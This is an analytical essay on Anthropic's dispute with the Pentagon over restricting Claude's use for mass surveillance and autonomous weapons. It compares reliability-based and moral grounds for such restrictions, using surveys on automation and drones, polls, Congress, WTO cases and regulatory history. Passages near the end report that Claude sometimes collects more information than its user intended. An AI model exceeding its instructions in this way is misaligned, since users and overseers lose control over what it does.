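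Anthropic risked losing the contract by saying that its product was unfit for a use the Department wanted, which made its doubt more credible than a sales claim would have been. But the Department could not check a general statement about unreliability. Anthropic would have helped it more by sharing examples of failures, along with the number of attempts that produced them, because a list of failures alone doesn't show how common they are.

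The White House memorandum could give both sides a better basis for testing. It orders officials to develop standard test methods for national security AI and to plan a test range. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. A supplier that discovered a dangerous failure could warn the Department but under this policy could not stop the Department from using the system.

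Anthropic doesn't need data from the Department to argue that mass surveillance is wrong, but only the Department's records can show whether the Department obeys the restriction on surveillance.

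## Which kind of restriction does the public accept?

Few voters will read a test report on Claude, but researchers can give them a version of the perfect-performance test by asking whether they would object to a machine even if it performed well.

### Jobs people would give to a better machine

Simon Friis and James Riley used this method in *Performance or Principle*, a 2025 working paper. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated each of their assigned occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at a lower cost. The paper's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or ten occupations per participant.

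The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with better AI. Another 12% remained off-limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. On a repugnance scale from 1 to 7, automating clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and administrative law judges 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17.

That leaves about 30% of occupations that people neither wanted to automate nor considered off-limits. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives baker and nuclear reactor operator as examples of jobs that people hesitated to automate. Some participants may not have believed that a machine could do these jobs better, and others may have worried about unemployment. People who still object to automation when promised that it will perform well are therefore not always objecting on moral grounds.

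Riley warned that the answers were hypothetical and that people might be less comfortable once automation began. The design may also have exaggerated the change, since people who rate the same job twice can guess that the researchers expect their answer to change. Support for AI that only assists a human worker was about 94% even with current AI, which suggests that rules requiring human review would be popular.

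### Drones that make fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka applied the same idea to weapons. In June 2022, they gave 999 American adults a fictional scenario in which a UN-backed force planned to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose the target itself.

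When the scenario did not mention error rates, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when people read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when they read that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to do so. Starting from 7%, these changes imply shares of roughly 13% and 61%. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little, and by the same calculation about a third still preferred the piloted drone.

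Many people evidently assumed that the autonomous drone was less accurate. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents on average put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so doubts about accuracy do not explain all of the opposition.

A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about human dignity, including one about a machine that would carry out executions in prisons. People who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them still chose it when the piloted drone was even modestly more dangerous to civilians. Telling people that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

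Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

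These experiments suggest that the public would accept a reliability-based restriction on autonomous weapons but might stop supporting it once the weapons made fewer mistakes than people. Rosendorf and colleagues drew the same conclusion and advised campaigners for regulation to use moral arguments as well as arguments about accidents.

### Objections that survive good performance

The results differ when researchers ask people directly for their reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, about 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line". Only 42% of opponents worried about technical malfunctions, according to survey results cited in the same article. One explanation is that people can state a principle in a poll without giving anything up, whereas participants in the drone experiment had to choose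 between the principle and civilian lives.

The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found more stubborn resistance. In nine studies covering fields such as medicine, law and the military, people objected to machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. The researchers tried presenting the machine as an adviser, as more expert, or as more capable of experience. Some of these changes showed promise, but none easily removed the aversion. Bigman and Gray attributed part of it to the belief that moral judgement requires a mind that can feel as well as think.

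Later researchers have extended this work but not directly replicated it. *Robo-investment aversion* applied the idea to financial decisions. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people avoided algorithms more often when the consequences were more serious, even though this reduced their chances of success. A low error rate may therefore not be enough to win acceptance for the most serious uses.

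People can also object to a type of weapon regardless of how it performs. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) asked Americans about military strikes that varied in weapon, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Civilian deaths mattered most, but when all else was equal, people still preferred cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They often supported a less effective or deadlier strike if it used a weapon they preferred. The study does not list autonomous weapons among those it covered, but it shows that moral objections to a weapon can outweigh its expected results.

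The largest recent survey suggests that such objections apply to a narrow set of military uses of AI. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). Respondents in every country supported the fully autonomous weapon least.

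The researchers also measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed with such statements were less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon (standardised association −0.17), but about as supportive as others of the six military uses combined (−0.02). The belief that AI benefits society was a stronger predictor of support in both cases. A developer that refused all military work on principle would probably have less public support than one that refused only fully autonomous weapons.

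There is much less experimental evidence about surveillance. None of these studies tested whether people would accept mass surveillance if it became more accurate, which is the question that matters for Anthropic's other restriction.

### Polls on the Anthropic dispute

Two polls asked Americans about the dispute while it was in the news. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, the day before Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned that poll. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

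| Poll | Choice offered | Company's side | Government's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Let AI companies restrict uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or require them to give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
| Morning Consult | Penalising Anthropic is government overreach, or is necessary for national security | 47% | 29% |
| Change Research | The company decides, the military may use the technology anyway, or they compromise | 42% | 17% |
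| Change Research | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% |

None of these questions separates the two restrictions, but Morning Consult did ask about each use separately. It found that 54% of adults were very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement, and 53% about mass surveillance of Americans by their government. In addition, 54% considered AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% considered it necessary for safety.

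Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports another Morning Consult poll, commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Of 2,200 adults surveyed from 6 to 8 March, 75% wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance. On these measures, the public worried about both uses almost equally. But people can dislike a use without thinking a company should be able to forbid it.

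The February poll also shows that many people have both kinds of objection to autonomous weapons. In the poll, 75% agreed with a reliability-based reason, that AI is "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 79% agreed with a lasting principle, that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 54% must have agreed with both. The drone experiment suggests that some of this majority would give up the principle if the machine became safer.

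A pollster could test whether the reason for a restriction affects support for it by randomly dividing people into four groups. Two groups would read about a company that forbids autonomous weapons, and the other two about a company that forbids mass surveillance. For each use, one group would read that the company doubts its system's reliability, and the other would read that the company considers the use wrong. All four groups would then answer the same question about whether the company should be allowed to refuse.

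### How much wording changes the answers

Support for letting companies set limits depends partly on the choices pollsters offer. In the February poll, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53% when the alternative was full military access. When Change Research offered a compromise as well, 23% chose it and only 42% wanted the company to decide alone.

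The poll question about Anthropic and Hegseth described both sides in loaded terms. Voters read that Anthropic's rules were intended "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth believed AI companies had a duty to support national defence "without conditions". Both descriptions probably helped Anthropic, because few people favour misuse and many dislike unconditional demands.

Naming the two sides also seems to have divided people by party. In the February poll, 43% of Republicans said that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses. In the March poll, only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic and 62% with Hegseth, while 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic. The polls differed in timing, sample and wording, so the names alone may not explain the change. In February, 56% of people had also heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute.

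Results on autonomous weapons vary even more. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports that 24% of Americans supported the use of such weapons in war and 52% opposed it. Only 7% preferred the autonomous drone when a piloted one was available. Yet in the nine-country survey, Americans on average rated an AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention on the approving side of the scale. The question used the term "defense system" and offered no human alternative.

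In 2016, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Charli Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva over how to measure public opinion on autonomous weapons. Horowitz had found that opposition weakened when a scenario made the weapons more useful than the alternatives. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Carpenter objected that his scenarios favoured the weapons, and that he would have complained if she had described robots slaughtering civilians. She preferred plain questions without a scenario. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that such questions mix opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, so a pacifist's answer may have nothing to do with autonomy.

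Carpenter's objection applies to the drone experiment too, because the researchers never described the autonomous drone as more error-prone than the piloted one. But Horowitz is right that only a comparison can show what people would give up for a principle. Plain questions are better for measuring what people think today, and scenarios are better for predicting what they might think if the technology improves.

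### Should a company decide?

The polls measure whether people like a company's limits, not whether the company has any right to impose them on an elected government. Majority approval would not make it right to spy on an unpopular minority, either.

Opponents of private restrictions argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth, Michael and AFPI all made this argument against a private veto over lawful military operations. DW reported that Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said no company would dictate to the military. One voter told Change Research that Anthropic was like a fork maker "saying you aren't allowed to use them right handed".

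People who admire Anthropic's restrictions might object to restrictions set by a company with different values. Suppose Congress voted to defend an ally under attack, and a developer that disapproved of the ally refused to let its model help plan the defence. Many of Anthropic's supporters would probably resent that refusal, even though the developer would be exercising the same freedom as Anthropic.

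The simplest reply is that refusing to help someone is different from governing them. The Pentagon can buy another model, build its own or do without, so one company's refusal does not decide what the country may do. This reply is strong when there are many suppliers. It would be weaker if only one company had a suitable model, or if all the leading developers agreed on the same restriction, because their terms would then work much like a law nobody had voted for. It is also weaker when a supplier's product is already part of military systems, since replacing it takes time.

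Another reply appeals to professional responsibility. Society expects an engineer to refuse to certify an unsafe bridge even if an elected mayor wants it opened, because the engineer answers to the people who will cross it as well as to the client. An AI developer can claim a similar duty to the civilians its model might endanger. But engineers work under licences and published standards, and a board can discipline them. No such body licenses AI developers, so outsiders have a harder time checking their sense of duty.

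Anthropic relied most on the argument that the law has gaps. If Congress wrote the privacy laws before AI could combine millions of records, a practice can be legal even though Congress never chose to permit it. Allowing "any lawful use" then gives the executive a power that Congress may never have considered. This argument weakens the claim that the Pentagon speaks for voters, but it does not show that Anthropic does. It also supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one.

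### Does expertise answer the objection?

A reliability-based restriction seems easier to defend against the charge that a private company is taking over decisions that belong to the government. The developer does not dispute the government's aims and says only that its product cannot achieve them safely. It also knows the product better than military officials do. A company that objects to surveillance on moral grounds lacks both advantages.

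A developer that restricts its system on reliability grounds is judging its own product, and the government has to take its word unless it can test the system. A company with a moral objection could keep finding new defects, and one that feared lawsuits could call the product unready for years. The developer also decides what error rate is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

A developer's expertise gives it good grounds to warn a government customer and to insist that someone test the system. It is a weaker reason for the developer to have the final say after a fair test, when the government knows the risks and answers to voters for taking them. The developer could still decline to take part, but it would be relying on its freedom to refuse rather than its expertise, as it would with a moral objection.

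The public does not seem to want either the military or AI companies to decide how AI is used. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics review board. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% were unsure. This is compatible with majority support for companies' limits, because people may want companies to be able to say no without trusting them to decide everything.

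### What Congress has done

If neither a company nor the executive should have the final say, the obvious alternative is for Congress to set the limits, as Amodei himself said. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Rocco's announcement that the public's wishes on surveillance and human oversight should guide policymakers. Several voters who rejected the fixed answers in the Change Research poll called for congressional oversight instead. But Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress had stalled on military AI.

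Congress has come closest to addressing Amodei's main worry about surveillance with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

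Supporters have since tried to attach similar limits to the renewal of FISA, the main law on foreign intelligence surveillance. In a poll by Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, 37% of voters wanted FISA renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37% did not want it renewed at all. The poll deserves some caution because it comes from a campaign group, but voters were asked about a specific change to the law.

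Congress has addressed autonomy most directly for nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The main American rule on autonomy in other weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the executive can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

A law on surveillance could state the moral limit directly. In the February poll, 46% said that the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets with a warrant, a condition that judges already know how to apply. A law on autonomous weapons could require an independent test and a report of the results to congressional committees. It could separately specify whether a human must approve every attack.

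Legislation would affect some arguments for private restrictions more than others. If Congress openly considered bulk purchases of personal data and voted to allow them, Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up. It could still refuse to help on grounds of conscience, but it would be opposing a decision made by elected representatives.

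## What happens when one kind of reason is presented as the other?

A company has an incentive to present a moral objection as a technical one if it expects officials to overrule the moral objection, and to appeal to conscience if it cannot prove that its system is unfit. It can do either without lying, because most restrictions have several reasons behind them and people tend to stress the one their audience will accept. This is easiest to see where the law requires different proof for each kind of reason, as world trade law does.

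### Two European import bans

In the 1980s, the European Communities (now the EU) banned growth hormones in cattle and imports of meat from treated animals. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1996. The EU defended it as a health measure, and a WTO agreement requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment.

In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled that the United States and Canada first had to make a plausible case that the EU's ban was not based on a risk assessment. The EU then had to produce an assessment that reasonably supported the ban. It did not have to prove that the risk exceeded any minimum level, and it could rely on a minority view among qualified scientists. It could also take into account the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones.

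The EU lost even under this fairly lenient test. Most of its studies concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice. Others showed that such hormones could cause cancer but did not examine the residues left in meat. One expert estimated that of the roughly 110,000 breast cancer cases expected among a million women, one would come from eating treated meat, but he had not studied the residues himself. The EU had also never properly assessed the danger of misuse. Anthropic's general evidence against autonomous weapons had a similar gap.

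The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* reports that after the EU lost the dispute, the United States and Canada won permission in 1999 to impose 100% duties on EU exports worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million. The EU kept its ban and in 2003 issued a new directive based on a new risk assessment, which found that one of the six hormones caused cancer.

The EU instead gave a moral reason for its 2009 ban on seal products, which was that many Europeans objected to the way hunters killed seals. When Canada and Norway challenged the ban, the EU therefore had to show that it was "necessary to protect public morals", an exception in the main WTO treaty on trade in goods. Canada argued that the EU had to demonstrate a risk to public morals, and that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and deer hunts.

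The Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2014. It held that the methods scientists use to assess health risks are of little help in identifying a society's morals, and that a government may protect animals more strictly in one setting than in another. Canada also suggested a technical answer to the moral objection, which was to admit products from hunts that inspectors had certified as humane, but the Appellate Body did not consider this a reasonably available alternative.

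The EU still had to justify how it applied the ban, and it failed to do so. It allowed products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, which in practice favoured Greenland over Canada and Norway. According to the WTO's case summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021), the EU had not shown that this exception met the treaty's conditions on discrimination. Whitsitt and Bankes noted in *Sealing* (2014) that Canadian and EU officials both claimed victory. The EU tightened the exception in 2015 and kept the ban.

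A government with weak scientific evidence therefore has a reason to make a moral argument. If it wants to ban meat from cloned animals but its own scientists find the meat safe, its lawyers would probably advise it to talk about citizens' objections to cloning and say little about health.

Tribunals can detect some disguised reasons by looking for inconsistency. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body wrote that arbitrary differences in how strictly a government treats comparable risks may be a "warning" signal of hidden trade protection. The EU had allowed other growth promoters in pig feed, but the Appellate Body cleared it of hiding trade protection.

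### Policy presented as science

American regulators have had the opposite incentive. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argued that agencies setting limits on toxic chemicals exaggerate the role of science to avoid accountability for their policy decisions.

These agencies can answer only part of their question with science. Researchers can count the nasal tumours that high doses of formaldehyde cause in mice, but the count doesn't show what low doses do to people, so someone has to choose a method for estimating the second from the first. For the chemical perchloroethylene, experts tried two possible values for each of three such choices, and the resulting risk estimates differed by a factor of 35,000. An official who picks the cautious values is deciding how much risk the public should bear, although the result looks like a measurement.

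Some officials do not notice that they have made a policy choice, while others hide it deliberately. In the worst cases, officials choose the policy first and then adjust the science to fit it.

Wagner considered this rational behaviour for an agency. The public wanted both near-absolute safety and less regulation, so officials avoided admitting to any compromise between them. Courts demanded detailed technical explanations. Technical language meant that fewer outsiders could comment on a rule, and it discouraged the White House and Congress from second-guessing it. Scientists gained influence and possibly research money. One head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said he wanted scientists to supply the numbers for an ozone limit because this would "lend more credibility to the decision".

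Campaigners and industry seldom exposed the practice, because they did the same thing. In 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that kept ripening apples on the tree. It estimated that Alar would cause 240 cancers per million children who ate average amounts of treated food. A group funded mainly by industry answered that no scientific evidence showed approved pesticide residues had ever made anyone ill. The campaigners' figures differed from the EPA's mostly because the two made different assumptions about Alar's potency and how many apples children ate. Neither side explained this. People stopped buying the apples and the manufacturer withdrew Alar, but the public had little chance to discuss how much risk to children was acceptable.

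Wagner blamed the charade for part of the delay in regulation. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15% of the standards needed under laws that required a scientific basis. Experts spent years debating questions that science could not answer, and ordinary people could not take part. Agencies that hid the gaps in their knowledge also gave researchers less reason to fill them. She proposed requiring agencies to separate the science in each decision from the policy, and having courts check that they had done so accurately.

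An agency could also call a scientific question a policy choice to escape scientific scrutiny. Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, responded to Wagner from the industry's side in *The Reverse Science Charade*.

### When a court tests the stated reason

A court can test a safety reason against evidence without deciding whether anyone sincerely held it. In 2013, Texas required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and required abortion clinics to meet the standards for outpatient surgical centres. Its stated reason was women's health. Under constitutional law at the time, a state could regulate abortion for safety but could not ban it before a fetus could survive outside the womb. A legislator who objected to abortion on moral grounds therefore had a reason to argue from safety.

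In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down both requirements by five votes to three. Trial evidence showed that serious complications had been very rare before the law, so the majority found no significant health problem for the admitting-privileges rule to solve. The surgical-centre rule did not help women who took abortion pills, because complications would generally arise after they had left the clinic. Texas had waived that rule, at least in part, for nearly two-thirds of the other facilities it covered, but for no abortion clinic. The number of abortion clinics had fallen from about 40 to about 20, and the surgical-centre rule would have left seven or eight.

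The U.S. Supreme Court's majority weighed the law's benefits against its burdens and did not rule on the legislators' motives. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this test was much stricter than precedent allowed, and Justice Samuel Alito argued that the statistics did not justify striking down the requirements entirely.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled the constitutional framework behind that decision, so judges no longer apply this test to abortion laws. States may now restrict abortion on openly moral grounds, so legislators have less need to give a safety reason. Texas prohibits nearly all abortions.

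### Should critics of an AI system say that it fails or that it is wrong?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that debates about AI turn to ethics too soon. Many deployed systems do not work, yet scholars, journalists and policymakers often assume they do and discuss how to make them fair. The paper classifies these failures, including attempts at impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment and exaggerated claims by sellers. Failure is also a practical basis for criticism because people can measure it and vendors find it harder to dismiss than a moral complaint based on contested values.

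Some critics of face recognition argue that complaints about its accuracy encourage better surveillance. The companies that *Gender Shades* criticised improved their products within months. The programmer Nabil Hassein had warned of this in his 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. He saw no reason to help software recognise Black people when the police would use it to watch them.

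The two arguments are compatible. In the AI Now Institute's *Skewed Grading Algorithms Fuel Backlash Beyond the Classroom*, Raji herself criticised the habit of treating even well-supported objections as calls for small fixes instead of reconsidering whether the system is fit for its purpose.

The argument that a system doesn't work can support a lasting ban if the system's task is impossible. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) calls such systems "Impossible AI" and recommends refusing them rather than reforming them. But matching faces is clearly possible, so an opponent of face-matching software who relied only on its errors would now have a much weaker case.

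### Did Anthropic disguise its reasons?

Critics could accuse Anthropic of recasting a moral objection to surveillance as a technical one. Amodei's public objection was moral, but according to the federal court for the Northern District of California, in his emails to the Pentagon he based both restrictions on Claude's training and testing, which had never covered mass surveillance. Anthropic had a motive for the change of emphasis, since an official is more likely to defer to a company about its product than about civil liberties.

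Hegseth accused the company of "duplicity", but he meant that its moral language hid a desire for power over the military.

The best reply to the charge is that both reasons can be sincere. An engineer may worry that Claude will collect more information than its user intended and also believe that the government should not run the programme at all. Amodei had made the moral reason public in January, and his emails also mentioned the gaps in existing law.

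The evidence therefore does not show deception, but it supports a milder criticism. Anthropic may have been sincerely concerned that Claude would collect too much, but it would presumably have kept the surveillance restriction even if engineers had fixed that problem. Amodei did not make this clear in the emails the court describes.

Supporters may have misread the weapons restriction in the opposite direction. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Anthropic's statement described the restriction as "not wrong but early", and worried that some of Anthropic's employees and outside supporters had not noticed that the company might one day be happy to power such weapons.

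The government's own reasons drew a similar accusation. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* compares Anthropic's case with *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. In Anthropic's case, the Northern District of California pointed out that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model weeks after calling the company a security threat. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a supplier it considered so dangerous.

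### What misdescription costs

If Anthropic had given only the technical reason for restricting surveillance, and had still refused to allow it after the Pentagon fixed the problem, officials would have had good reason to doubt the company's next safety warning, even if it concerned a real defect.

Giving the wrong kind of reason also distorts testing. A developer that presents a moral objection as a technical fault can choose unusually hard trials to make its system fail. A customer who suspects this has little reason to share data or pay for tests. If a developer instead presents a technical fault as a moral objection, the fault may go unmeasured. Customers who do not share the developer's values may ignore a real danger, and others may keep avoiding the system after it has become safe.

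People can also fail to discuss the question they actually disagree about. Engineers could argue for months about how often Claude exceeds its instructions without anyone deciding whether the government should be able to buy records of its citizens' movements.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by stating both reasons before negotiations or tests begin. It should also say what would remove each reason and whether either would justify the restriction on its own. For surveillance, Anthropic could have written that Claude sometimes gathers more than its user intends, that engineers might be able to fix this, and that the company would still refuse until Congress updated the law.

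Listing both reasons is not enough if readers cannot tell which one is decisive, as the disagreement over Amodei's reasons for the weapons restriction showed.

People also find it much harder to give their real reason when it will lose them the case. A Texas legislator who had cited only a moral objection in 2013 would have made the clinic rules easier to strike down. A customer that wants honest reasons from its suppliers should therefore not punish them for giving a kind it dislikes. The Pentagon, for example, could promise that a supplier that declines a use on either ground will lose only the contract for that use.
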